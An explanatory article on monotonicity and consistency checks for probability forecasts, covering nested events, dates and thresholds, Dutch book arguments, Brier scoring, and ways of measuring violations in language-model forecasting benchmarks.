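# Monotonicity checks on forecasts across dates, thresholds and nested events

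## The rule that a broader event is at least as likely

A monotonicity check tests whether forecasts of related events are in an order that the rules of probability allow. If one event cannot happen without a broader event also happening, the broader event must be at least as likely. Researchers apply the check to language models and people, mostly on questions about the future, where nobody can look up the right answer yet.

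Suppose a forecaster gives a bridge under construction a probability of 0.15 of opening to traffic by the end of 2027, 0.40 by the end of 2028 and 0.30 by the end of 2030. Each number might be sensible on its own, but 0.40 and 0.30 cannot both be right, because a bridge that has opened by the end of 2028 has also opened by the end of 2030. These two events are nested, meaning that the inner one (opening by 2028) cannot happen without the outer one (opening by 2030). All three events form a chain, in which each implies the next. The 0.40 and 0.30 forecasts are an inversion, a pair that gives the inner event the higher probability.

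### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. It is hard to call a single forecast of 0.40 right or wrong, since neither outcome refutes it. Over many questions a grade becomes possible, and the usual one is the Brier score. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the gap between forecast and outcome, and take the average. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a study of how to correct language models' forecasts, write it this way for n forecasts p and outcomes Y:

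Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. The forecast of 0.40 for the bridge opening by 2028 will score 0.36 if the bridge opens in time and 0.16 if it does not.

Brier (1950) introduced the score at the U.S. Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which applied it to forecasts of rain. Brier's version added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale. In the paper's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42.

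Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed, and squared error is such a score. Someone who believes an event has probability p and announces x expects a penalty of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (x − p)². Only the last term depends on the announcement, and it is zero when x equals p. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes 0.6, whose expected penalty is 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for announcing 0.6 and 0.47 for announcing 0.65, so the forecaster would do better to exaggerate. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when forecasters minimize their expected penalty by announcing what they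 believe.

Unless the bridge opens early, nobody can finish scoring the forecasts this way before the end of 2030, but anyone can see the inversion on the day the forecaster writes the numbers down.

### The proof, and what a difference means

Write A for the inner event and B for the outer one. The proof takes two lines:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B happens without A)

P(B happens without A) ≥ 0, so P(B) ≥ P(A)

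The outer event consists of the inner event plus the cases where only the outer one occurs. These two parts cannot both happen, so their probabilities add, and since no probability is negative, the outer event is at least as likely as the inner one. Additivity and non-negativity are two of the axioms on which Andrey Kolmogorov built modern probability theory in 1933. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) derives the rule from the same two axioms, then tests language models against it. The proof holds however much the forecaster knows about bridges, but both probabilities must be based on the same knowledge. A forecaster who hears in June that the builder has gone bankrupt may well assign "by 2030" a lower probability in July than they assigned "by 2028" in May.

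Subtracting P(A) from both sides of the first line shows that the difference between the two forecasts is the probability that B happens without A. For two dates, that is the probability that the event first happens between them. If the forecaster had said 0.55 for 2030, the forecasts of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.55 would have given a probability of 0.15 that the bridge opens by 2027, 0.25 that it opens during 2028, 0.15 that it opens in 2029 or 2030, and 0.45 that it opens later or never. With 0.30 for 2030 instead, the probability of an opening in 2029 or 2030 is −0.10.

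The rule allows equality, so a forecaster who gives 0.40 for both 2028 and 2030 commits no inversion. But equal forecasts imply that the bridge has no chance of opening in the two years between, and for most events that would be a strange belief. It is easy to imply this by accident, for instance by giving both questions the same round number.

### Dates, thresholds and broader events

If a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, a later deadline makes the event broader, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. The reverse is true of questions about whether something will last. A bridge that stays open without a break through 2030 has also stayed open through 2028, so the probability for 2030 can't be higher than the one for 2028.

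The rule also applies to thresholds. In an election example from Yuan and colleagues, a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so "at least 1%" must get at least as high a probability. The difference between the two forecasts is the probability of a margin of at least 1% but less than 5%. The lower threshold gives the broader event when a question asks whether a quantity will exceed some level, and the higher threshold does when it asks whether the quantity will fall below some level.

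Filbry and colleagues found inversions of both kinds in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, when they asked it each question in a separate chat. The model gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% to Russia controlling at least 75% of it. Together, these answers imply a probability of minus 20% for a share between 70% and 75%. The model also gave 80% to Nvidia's stock closing below $150 on some day in 2026 and 90% to it closing below $140, although any close below $140 is also below $150. Asking which event implies the other is a safer way to avoid mistakes about direction than remembering which number should be bigger.

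Events can also be nested without a date or numerical threshold linking them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. That model must assign at least 50% to Argentina surviving the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament without doing so. Including the rounds in between makes a longer chain (winning, reaching the final, reaching the semi-final, leaving the group). The differences between these probabilities are also probabilities of events. For example, the probability of reaching the final minus the probability of winning is the probability of losing the final.

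The rule doesn't apply when one change to a question broadens the event and another narrows it. For example, neither "at least 20% by 2030" nor "at least 10% by 2028" implies the other, because the first has a later date but a higher threshold.

### The sure-loss argument

The traditional argument against breaking the rule treats forecasts as prices. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who gives the event a probability of 0.40 should regard 0.40 as a fair price at which to buy or sell the ticket.

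A bettor can exploit the inverted forecasts by buying a "by 2030" ticket from the forecaster for 0.30 and selling the forecaster a "by 2028" ticket for 0.40, which puts the bettor 0.10 ahead. If the bridge opens by 2028, both tickets pay 1 and the payments cancel, so the bettor keeps the 0.10. If it opens in 2029 or 2030, only the "by 2030" ticket pays, and the bettor gains 1.10 in total. If it has not opened by the end of 2030, neither ticket pays, and the bettor keeps the 0.10.

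The same trade works against any inversion. Filbry and colleagues write out the stakes: the forecaster ends up holding one ticket on the inner event and owing one on the outer event. The ticket in hand never pays unless the other pays too, so the forecaster always loses at least the size of the inversion. (A guaranteed profit of this kind also serves as a measure of inconsistency, under the name arbitrage metric.)

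The argument comes from a 1931 essay by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, translates the central passage. De Finetti grants that in a single bet a person's love or fear of risk may matter more than their degree of belief. He therefore imagines a bookmaker who has to take any bet on the listed events, for or against, on the same terms. Such a bookmaker can be made to lose for certain unless those terms obey the theorems of probability. De Finetti called a bookmaker who obeys them coherent, and he kept that term in his longer French work, *La prévision* (1937). The English philosopher Frank Ramsey had remarked in passing in 1926 that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who broke the laws of probability. Philosophers now call the bettor's set of trades a Dutch book.

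The main objection is that a possible loss doesn't show that the forecaster's beliefs are faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the forecaster can decline to bet, or may never meet a bettor clever enough to profit. The trade also works in reverse. Someone who buys "by 2028" from the forecaster at 0.40 and sells the forecaster "by 2030" at 0.30 gives the forecaster a sure gain, which by the same reasoning should count in favor of the incoherent beliefs.

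Defenders of the argument reply that the money is only an illustration, and that the bets reveal an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone trades. This reply seems persuasive to me for nested events.

The "by 2030" ticket pays whenever the "by 2028" ticket does, and in some other cases too, yet the forecaster values it at 0.10 less. The reply still assumes that beliefs correspond to prices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts its conclusion only under idealised assumptions about that link. The link is weaker still for a language model, which outputs a probability without betting anything on it.

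The rule can also be defended with the Brier score instead of bets. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) credits this defence to de Finetti as well, saying that his work of 1974 gave coherence a second sense, in which no rival set of forecasts is sure to get a better Brier score. Predd and colleagues proved more generally that, under any proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent rival with a lower total penalty whatever happens, and no coherent set has such a rival. In the bridge example, forecasting 0.35 for both dates gives a lower total penalty in every case. The table shows the total squared error of the two forecasts in each case.

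| What happens | Penalty for 0.40 and 0.30 | Penalty for 0.35 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge opens by 2028 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Bridge opens in 2029 or 2030 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Bridge has not opened by 2030 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The inverted forecaster therefore loses accuracy for no benefit, though the loss may be small, since the guaranteed improvement is only 0.005. Coherence doesn't guarantee a good score. A forecaster who gives 0.05 for both dates obeys the rule but receives a penalty of 1.805 if the bridge opens by 2028, more than twice the inverted forecaster's penalty in that case.

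### What an inversion proves

Fluri and colleagues describe a general method for checking consistency, and the order rule is one case of it. If inputs related by P must have true answers related by Q, then a model's answers to those inputs should also be related by Q. The tester has to be able to verify both relations but does not need to know any of the true answers. In a monotonicity check, P is "this event implies that one" and Q is "this probability is no higher than that one". Other choices of P and Q give other checks, such as whether two wordings of the same question get equal probabilities, or whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.

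If the questions really are nested, a failed check proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. If the right figures for the bridge are 0.20 by 2028 and 0.30 by 2030, only the 2028 forecast is wrong. If they are 0.40 and 0.60, only the 2030 forecast is wrong. If they are 0.70 and 0.90, both forecasts are far too low. Passing these checks, however many times, doesn't prove that a model's answers are correct.

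The meaning of "wrong" here depends on one's view of probability. Yuan and colleagues assume that each event has a true probability, which nobody observes, and that a forecast can differ from it. De Finetti denied that probabilities exist outside people's beliefs. On his view, the forecaster is mistaken only in holding both 0.40 and 0.30, and can fix this by changing either number.

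## Which questions are nested and which only look nested

Two questions are nested if a yes on the inner one guarantees a yes on the outer one. This depends on their written resolution rules, which can break the link even when the titles look nested. The test is to look for a counterexample, however far-fetched, in which the inner question resolves yes and the outer one resolves no.

Take winning the US presidency (A) and winning a major party's nomination (B). They look nested, but an independent could in principle become president, so the proof of the order rule has a term left over:

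P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A without B) ≤ P(B) + P(A without B)

A forecaster can therefore rate A as more likely than B, but the gap can't exceed the chance of A happening without B. Someone who gives a politician a 0.30 chance of winning the presidency and a 0.20 chance of winning the nomination implies at least a 10% chance that the politician wins the presidency without a nomination. Those forecasts are consistent, but hardly anyone would defend that belief. When A is truly nested in B, the chance of A without B is zero, so rating A above B is always an error.

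Fluri and colleagues mostly kept to rules that hold without exception, which they call "hard" constraints. They expected to find fewer errors this way, but each one would be real.

The table applies the counterexample test to some pairs that are easy to misjudge.

| First question | Second question | Is it an error to rate the first higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge opens in 2028 | Bridge opens by the end of 2028 | Yes |
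| Bridge opens in 2028 | Bridge opens in 2030 | No |
| Unemployment above 10% on 31 December 2028 | Unemployment above 10% on 31 December 2030 | No |
| Unemployment above 10% on 31 December 2028 | Unemployment above 10% on any day up to 31 December 2028 | Yes |
| Vote share of 20 to 30% | Vote share of 10 to 20% | No |
| Vote share of 10 to 20% | Vote share of at least 10% | Yes |
| Over 30,000 deaths by one agency's count | Over 25,000 deaths by another agency's count | No, but a large gap needs explaining |
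| Missile test in February or March | Missile test in March or April | No |
| Bridge opens by 2028 if the builder finds new money | Bridge opens by 2030 if the builder goes bankrupt | No |
| Bridge opens by 2028, forecast made in May | Bridge opens by 2030, forecast made in July | No |

### Dates and deadlines

Most people use "by 2028" to mean by the end of 2028, but some use it to mean before 2028 begins. On the second reading, a bridge that first opens "by 2028" cannot first open "in 2028", so either outcome may be more likely.

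Good question writers state the rule explicitly. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question from the forecasting site Metaculus on whether the Cavendish banana, the variety that dominates world trade, will make up less than half of banana exports "before 2035". The rules count any year from 2018 to 2034. One year below half is enough for a yes, even if the Cavendish recovers afterwards, so the same question with an earlier deadline would be nested in this one.

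A question about the state of things on one date is not nested in the same question about a later date. During a recession, a forecaster might give 0.30 to unemployment being above 10% on 31 December 2028 and 0.05 to it being above 10% two years later. These forecasts are coherent because unemployment can come down again. If both questions said "on any day up to" the date, the same two numbers would be an inversion.

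In ForecastBench, wording can easily hide this difference. The benchmark issues new forecasting questions every two weeks, some taken from prediction markets and others generated by software from public data. For each data question, the forecaster gives eight probabilities, for dates from seven days to ten years ahead. These eight probabilities look like a nested chain.

One question template from Karger and colleagues is whether the number of protests in Niger will increase by at least 10% over this month's value "by the resolution date". The benchmark resolves each question using only the value for the resolution date, though "by" could also be read as "at some point before". If protests surge in August and die down by October, the August question resolves yes and the October question no. Forecasts of 0.7 for August and 0.4 for October would therefore not violate monotonicity.

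The weather questions are a better example, though their wording is clearer. Karger and colleagues give one that asks whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on the resolution date than on the due date, 21 July 2024. The eight resolution dates include 20 August 2024, 17 January 2025 and 21 July 2025. A sensible forecaster would put the probability close to zero for January and near a half for July 2025. Forcing the eight forecasts into rising order would make them worse.

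Questions about whether an irreversible event will have happened by a certain date, such as the development of a vaccine, are nested. Questions about whether something will last are easier to get wrong. An athlete could lose a world record before 2028 and regain it by 2030, so still holding it in 2030 implies still holding it in 2028 only if "still" means without a break.

A tester therefore has to sort the templates before running a monotonicity check on ForecastBench's eight dates. Yuan and colleagues, who took their questions from ForecastBench, treated each dated version of a question as a separate starting point, without linking the dates, and had a language model write a new chain around each one.

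The original benchmark did contain real nested pairs elsewhere. Half of its 1,000 questions combined two simpler ones and asked for the probability of both happening, of one without the other, and of neither. Karger and colleagues drew the components from the same question set, so the language models also forecast each component on its own. The probability of both happening can never exceed the probability of either component on the same date.

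### Bands, sources and starting dates

Many forecasting sites divide a quantity into bands. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, asked what Germany's net perception of Ukraine would be in the 2026 Munich Security Report, and the answer was "Between 20% and 29%, inclusive". Bands exclude one another, so their probabilities can come in any order.

Adding bands together does give a chain. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1 to a figure below 10%, 0.2 to 10–19%, 0.5 to 20–29% and 0.2 to 30% or more. The implied probabilities are 0.9 for at least 10%, 0.7 for at least 20% and 0.2 for at least 30%. These sums are always in order, because each higher threshold leaves out a band and no band has a negative probability, so passing a monotonicity check on them is no evidence of good judgement. The check is informative only if the tester asks the threshold questions directly.

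Thresholds are nested only if both questions measure the same thing, which can take detailed rules to ensure. One question on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, concerns deaths in the Asia-Pacific during 2026 as recorded by ACLED, a database of political violence, which counted 28,759 for a comparable period covering 2024. The rules specify the data file and the column to add up. They cover the weeks beginning 3 January to 26 December 2026, so the period ends on 1 January 2027, and nobody will read the data before 12 January 2027. Under identical rules, "over 30,000 deaths" implies "over 25,000 deaths". That implication fails if the second question uses governments' own figures, because governments might report far fewer deaths. As in the presidency example, the first probability can then exceed the second, but by at most the chance that ACLED counts over 30,000 deaths while governments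 report 25,000 or fewer.

Two questions that rely on the same source can also resolve inconsistently if they use different versions of its data. Karger and colleagues point out that data sets change as new information comes in, and ForecastBench keeps re-resolving its data questions against the latest version. If a total is revised down between January and June, it could exceed a higher threshold in the January figures but not a slightly lower one in the June figures.

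People tend to look only at the deadline and overlook the starting date. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether North Korea would conduct a missile test between 1 February and 31 March 2026. A window from 1 January to 31 March contains that one, so its probability must be at least as high. A window from 1 March to 30 April has a later deadline, but its probability need not be as high because it excludes a test that happens only in February. For one period to contain another, it must start no later and end no earlier. If a forecaster answers a question about "within the next twelve months" on two different days, neither period contains the other, because the second starts and ends later.

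### Conditions and new information

The order rule still holds for conditional questions if both have the same condition. Given that the builder finds new money, the bridge is at least as likely to open by 2030 as by 2028. If the conditions differ, the rule does not apply, even if the events are nested. A football team that wins a tournament must have reached the final, but a forecaster can coherently give it a 20% chance of reaching the final and a 50% chance of winning if it gets there. The 50% covers only the cases in which the team reaches the final, so its overall probability of winning is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which is below 0.20 as the rule requires.

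Sometimes the condition is hidden in how researchers chose the questions. To avoid a long wait, they often test models on past questions and keep only those with a known answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a data set of questions that had resolved by January 2024. Because the deadline was still twelve years away, the question could only have resolved yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that data set had resolved early. A model that works this out will answer close to 1 for "before 2036" whatever it would otherwise predict, and a chain ending there will look well ordered because of how the questions were selected rather than how the model forecasts events in Sudan.

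News such as the builder's bankruptcy can justify a drop between two forecasting dates, but the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, should equal the current one. Suppose that in May someone gives the bridge 0.40 by 2028 and 0.55 by 2030. They see a 20% chance that the builder will collapse by July, which would cut the 2030 figure to 0.15, and otherwise they would raise it to 0.65. The weighted average, 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.65, is 0.55, the same as the May forecast. One time in five, the July forecast for 2030 will be far below the May forecast for 2028 without any error by the forecaster. But if July forecasts for the outer event were lower on average than May forecasts for the inner one across hundreds of unrelated projects, the forecasts would be flawed.

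This distinction is less clear for language models that search the web, because two searches on the same day can return different articles. Yuan and colleagues restricted their forecaster to sources published before each question's release date, which gives every question in a chain the same cut-off but not necessarily the same evidence. When an inversion arises this way, each forecast may be reasonable given what the model read. It still seems right to count it against the system as a whole, because the user receives both forecasts and can't rely on both.

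### Quantities that only grow or shrink

Some questions ask for a quantity instead of a probability. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest cannot fall, although the number of living climbers can. The 100 m world record cannot get slower unless officials annul it, as they did with Ben Johnson's 1987 time after a doping case. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records, and some of its forecasts had records getting worse over time.

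Write X for a growing count at the end of 2028 and Y for the same count at the end of 2030. However events turn out, Y is at least as large as X. So for any number c, "X is above c" implies "Y is above c", and this is an ordinary nested pair:

P(Y > c) ≥ P(X > c) for every c

The median therefore can't fall. The count has an even chance of exceeding its median, and the 2030 count is at least as likely as the earlier one to exceed any given value, so its median must be at least as high. The same argument works for every other quantile, such as the value that the count has a 10% chance of exceeding. The mean can't fall either, because Y − X is never negative and so neither is its average.

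The most likely value of a cumulative count can be lower for a later date. Suppose a country plans a series of new reactors, and a forecaster thinks it will have finished 0, 5 or 10 of them by 2028, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the count is 0 in 2028, the program has ended and the count stays at 0. If it is 5, the count in 2030 is equally likely to be 5, 6, 7 or 8. If it is 10, the count in 2030 is equally likely to be 10, 11 or 12. The most likely count is therefore 5 in 2028 but 0 in 2030, when 0 still has probability 0.3 and every other possible count has probability 0.1.

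| Reactors finished | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2028 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability by 2030 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The count doesn't fall in any of these cases. The mean rises from 5 to 5.9, and the median rises from 5 to between 6 and 7. But the most likely value drops from 5 to 0, because the probability that was on 5 is now spread over four numbers, while the probability of 0 hasn't changed.

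A prompt that asks for a "single best estimate" is ambiguous, because the best estimate depends on how errors are penalized. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, the median minimizes the expected absolute error, and the most likely value has the best chance of being exactly right. A model that gives the most likely value could answer 5 for 2028 and 0 for 2030 without contradicting itself. A tester who wants a fall to count as proof of inconsistency should ask for the median and define it in the prompt, for instance as the number that the true count is equally likely to be above or below.

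The loophole is narrow because it requires probability to concentrate on one value and then spread out at later dates, while a second concentration, on a value closer to today's, stays intact. Forecasts of the 100 m record do have a concentration on today's record, but that is where the most likely value starts. For it to return there after moving to a faster time, forecasters would have to expect one particular faster time by one date and be unsure which faster time to expect by a later date. For the number of Everest climbers, most forecasters would have a distribution with a single smooth peak that moves up every year. If the best estimate of the record time rises from one date to a later one, or the best estimate of the number of climbers falls, that is strong evidence of an error but not proof.

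### Why whole prediction intervals should be ordered

A forecaster can also answer with a range, such as an 80% prediction interval, which usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. If the quantity can only grow over time, both ends must rise or stay the same as the date gets later.

Suppose a forecaster's interval for the number of people who have climbed Everest is 8,000 to 9,000 by the end of 2028 and 7,900 to 9,900 by the end of 2030, with a 10% chance that the count is below the lower end of each. The lower end falls from 8,000 to 7,900, which a check on the midpoints would miss because the midpoint rises from 8,500 to 8,900. The total can't fall over time, so a count below 7,900 in 2030 implies a count below 7,900 in 2028. The 2028 forecast must therefore put at least a 10% chance below 7,900, but it puts only 10% on everything below 8,000. The two intervals are consistent only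 if the 2028 count has no chance of landing between 7,900 and 8,000.

This mistake is easy to make because the further future is more uncertain, and the forecaster widens the interval in both directions, forgetting that the count cannot fall. The upper bound can rise as much as the forecaster likes for later dates, but the lower bound should never drop.

The ordering applies to intervals with the same fixed chance in each tail. It may not hold for forecasters who report the shortest range that has an 80% chance of containing the answer, because the ends of that range are not fixed quantiles. As the required chance shrinks, the shortest range closes in on the most likely value, so it can move the wrong way just as that value can.

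### Writing and checking nested questions by machine

Testing a model on thousands of chains requires more questions than people can easily write, so researchers have language models write them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a pipeline for ten kinds of consistency check in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). One, called Consequence, is the monotonicity check for a pair of questions.

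They began with base questions from forecasting sites, news articles and a language model's suggestions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, screened these for clear and precise rules, and only 242 of more than 500 questions from forecasting sites passed. GPT-4o then wrote the related questions, while the pipeline calculated the resolution dates systematically. That division seems wise, because much of the nesting can depend on dates. Finally, a language model checked each group of questions in a separate call and rejected groups that lacked the intended logical relation. For each kind of check, the study tested most forecasters on 500 groups, 200 based on forecasting sites and 300 on news.

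Paleka and colleagues report that the pipeline recorded the wrong outcome for less than 5% of news-based questions. This rate doesn't measure how often the implications between questions are false, because an outcome label can be right when an implication is false, and vice versa.

Yuan and colleagues measured errors in the nesting. They had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, write a chain around each of their 1,587 test questions. A language model acting as judge approved 1,562 of the chains and rejected 25. The researchers read 50 of the approved chains and found no false ones.

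A random sample of 50 approved chains contained no false ones, but some of the rest may still be false. If a share p of the approved chains were false, a sample of that size would contain none of them with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. Yuan and colleagues set this equal to 0.05 and solved for p, which gave a 95% upper bound of 5.82%, or about 91 of the 1,562 approved chains. They also give a bound of 1.98%, which pools the chains with 100 groups of questions that test other rules. The 5.82% bound is the relevant one for monotonicity, because a judge that recognizes negations well may be worse at recognizing implications.

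Even a few false chains can distort the results, because they are more likely than true ones to come out in the "wrong" order. Suppose 2% of 1,562 chains are false, which is about 31, and a forecaster's answers are out of order in half of them. If the forecaster also inverts 10% of the true chains, or about 153, then roughly one apparent inversion in eleven is spurious. If a better forecaster inverts only 1% of the true chains, about half of the apparent inversions are spurious. Reading every apparently inverted chain by hand, as well as a random sample of all the chains, would catch these cases, and there are fewer inverted chains to read when the forecaster is better.

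## Measuring the size of a violation

A forecaster who gives an inner event a probability one percentage point higher than the outer event breaks the same rule as one who puts it fifty points higher, but the fifty-point violation is worse. Researchers have measured the size of violations in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two forecasters counts as less consistent.

To compare these measures, suppose a forecaster gives the bridge a probability of 0.10 of opening by 2027, 0.40 by 2028, 0.30 by 2030 and 0.55 by 2035. This chain has one inversion, between 2028 and 2030. Paleka and colleagues require a measure of inconsistency to be zero if and only if the forecasts obey the rule. The best-known test of monotonicity in language models used a measure that does not meet this seemingly easy requirement.

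### Counting the pairs in order

The simplest measure is the share of neighbouring pairs that are in the right order. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, use it in Prophet Arena, a benchmark that asks language models about events traded on the prediction market Kalshi. They call it the logical chain score. For a chain of T events, starting with the innermost, it is:

score = (number of neighbouring pairs in which the forecast does not fall) / (T − 1)

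Two of the three neighbouring pairs in the bridge chain are in order, so it scores 2/3. If an event on Kalshi has several chains, Yang and colleagues average the chains' scores.

The score does not depend on how far the forecasts fall. The chain would still get 2/3 if the 2030 forecast were 0.39 or 0.11. The score also leaves out pairs that are not neighbours. Forecasts of 0.50, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 would get 2/3 as well, although the first exceeds the other three. Counting all six pairs would distinguish this chain from the original, which has five pairs in order rather than three.

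The rule allows ties, so a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything gets a perfect score. But there is no allowance for noise, and language models often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose a model's answers average 0.40 for 2028 and 0.41 for 2030, and each varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 0.02. The model will then produce an inversion about 36% of the time. These inversions will usually be tiny, but each will count as much as a drop of 50 percentage points.

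### Adding up the drops

Yuan and colleagues measure how far the forecasts fall. For a chain of k forecasts, ordered from the innermost event to the outermost, their formula is:

violation = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ max(0, pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁)

Each downward step contributes the size of its drop, and all other steps contribute zero. Statisticians call this a hinge, and the paper reports it as an L1 violation, meaning that the drops are not squared. The bridge chain has a total drop of 0.10, which averages 0.033 over its three steps.

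Dividing by the number of steps stops long chains from scoring higher merely because they have more steps, but it also lets correct steps dilute an error. Adding a "by 2040" forecast of 0.60 to the chain would reduce its score from 0.033 to 0.025 without correcting the inversion. Adding a "by 2029" forecast of 0.35 would reduce the score by the same amount, even though it creates a second inversion. The total drop would still be 0.10, now divided by four steps. The total is therefore easier to interpret for a single chain, while the average is more useful for comparing chains of different lengths.

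The formula also doesn't account for how many forecasts a drop involves. The chains 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 each contain one drop of 0.4. Raising the last forecast by 0.4 repairs the first chain, but repairing the second requires changes that total at least 0.8.

### The arbitrage metric

The bettor who exploited the inverted bridge forecasts made a guaranteed profit of 0.10 on one pair of tickets. If the bookmaker never changed prices, the bettor could repeat the trade forever, so even a tiny inversion would yield infinite profit. Paleka and colleagues get a finite number by replacing the bookmaker with an automated market maker, whose prices start at the forecaster's probabilities and move as people trade.

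The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee when trading with a logarithmic market maker. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to a earns log(a/p) if the event happens and log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where log is the natural logarithm and a negative result is a loss.

For nested events, let p be the forecast for the inner event and q the forecast for the outer one, with p above q. The trader moves p to a and q to b. Three outcomes are possible.

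| What happens | Trader's profit |
|---|---|
| Both events | log(a/p) + log(b/q) |
| Only the outer event | log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) + log(b/q) |
| Neither event | log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) + log((1 − b)/(1 − q)) |

Leave aside the middle row for a moment. The profit if both events happen depends only on the product ab. For any given product, the profit if neither happens is highest when a and b are equal, so the trader should move both prices to one value, r. A higher r increases the profit if both events happen and reduces it if neither does. The guaranteed profit is therefore highest when these two profits are equal:

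r²/(pq) = (1 − r)²/((1 − p)(1 − q))

r = √(pq) / (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

Substituting this r into either profit gives the metric:

violation = −2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

The middle row doesn't change the answer, because the trader earns more when only the outer event happens than in the other two cases. Since r lies between q and p, the trader then gains on both prices, whereas in the other cases a loss on one offsets part of the gain on the other. If p is no higher than q, no trade guarantees a profit and the metric is zero.

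Paleka and colleagues derive the same formula for two questions that mean the same thing and should get equal forecasts, but they calculate the metric for implications numerically. In their worked example, with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4, the trader guarantees a profit of 0.095 by moving both prices to 0.555. The formula above gives the same figures for an inner forecast of 0.7 and an outer one of 0.4, because the smallest change that removes an inversion makes the forecasts equal.

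For the bridge forecasts of 0.40 and 0.30, r is about 0.348 and the guaranteed profit is 0.011. If the bridge opens in 2029 or 2030, the trader makes 0.232. The whole chain also scores 0.011, because its other forecasts, 0.10 and 0.55, are already consistent with 0.348 and the trader can't increase the guaranteed profit by moving them.

A pair fails the check if it scores 0.01 or more. Paleka and colleagues say they had to pick some threshold, and chose one equivalent to giving the two main US parties probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 of winning the presidency, which total 110%. The inversion in the bridge chain barely fails. If the 2030 forecast were 0.31, the pair would score 0.009 and pass.

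Small inversions count for very little. When the gap is small, the metric is close to:

violation ≈ (p − q)² / (4m(1 − m)), where m is the midpoint of p and q

Halving the gap cuts the score to about a quarter. One inversion of 0.75 over 0.25 scores 0.288, while fifty inversions of 0.505 over 0.495 score 0.005 in total. The total drop is 0.50 in both cases, so the hinge measure is the same for both.

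### Whether small probabilities deserve extra weight

The term m(1 − m) in the approximation shrinks as the forecasts approach 0 or 1, so a gap of the same size scores higher there. The score is 0.016 for an inner forecast of 0.05 and an outer forecast of 0.01, but only 0.011 for 0.40 and 0.30, a gap more than twice as wide.

Paleka and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They object that linear measures treat forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation as no better than 0.89 and 0.01, since both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10. A similar comparison for nested events would be between forecasts of 0.40 for the narrower event and 0.30 for the broader one, and forecasts of 0.11 and 0.01. The hinge measure scores both pairs 0.10, but the arbitrage metric scores the second pair 0.057, about five times the first pair's score.

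Giving more weight to violations at low probabilities seems right when the ratio between the forecasts matters. An insurer given a 5% chance that a dam fails by 2028 and a 1% chance that it fails by 2030 could set premiums that differ by a factor of five, depending on which forecast it used. With forecasts of 0.40 and 0.30, the factor would be only 1.33. But the difference in expected loss depends on the absolute gap. If a failure would cost $100 million, the expected loss differs by $4 million between 0.05 and 0.01 and by $10 million between 0.40 and 0.30.

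The extra weight comes from the logarithm, not from the idea of arbitrage. The general definition in Paleka and colleagues allows any proper scoring rule. With squared error, the basis of the Brier score, the trader guarantees a profit of (p − q)²/2 by moving both prices to the midpoint. For the bridge forecasts of 0.40 and 0.30, this profit is 0.005, which equals the guaranteed improvement from replacing both with 0.35. For 0.05 and 0.01, it is only 0.0008. The logarithmic and squared-error versions of the metric therefore rank these two inversions in opposite orders.

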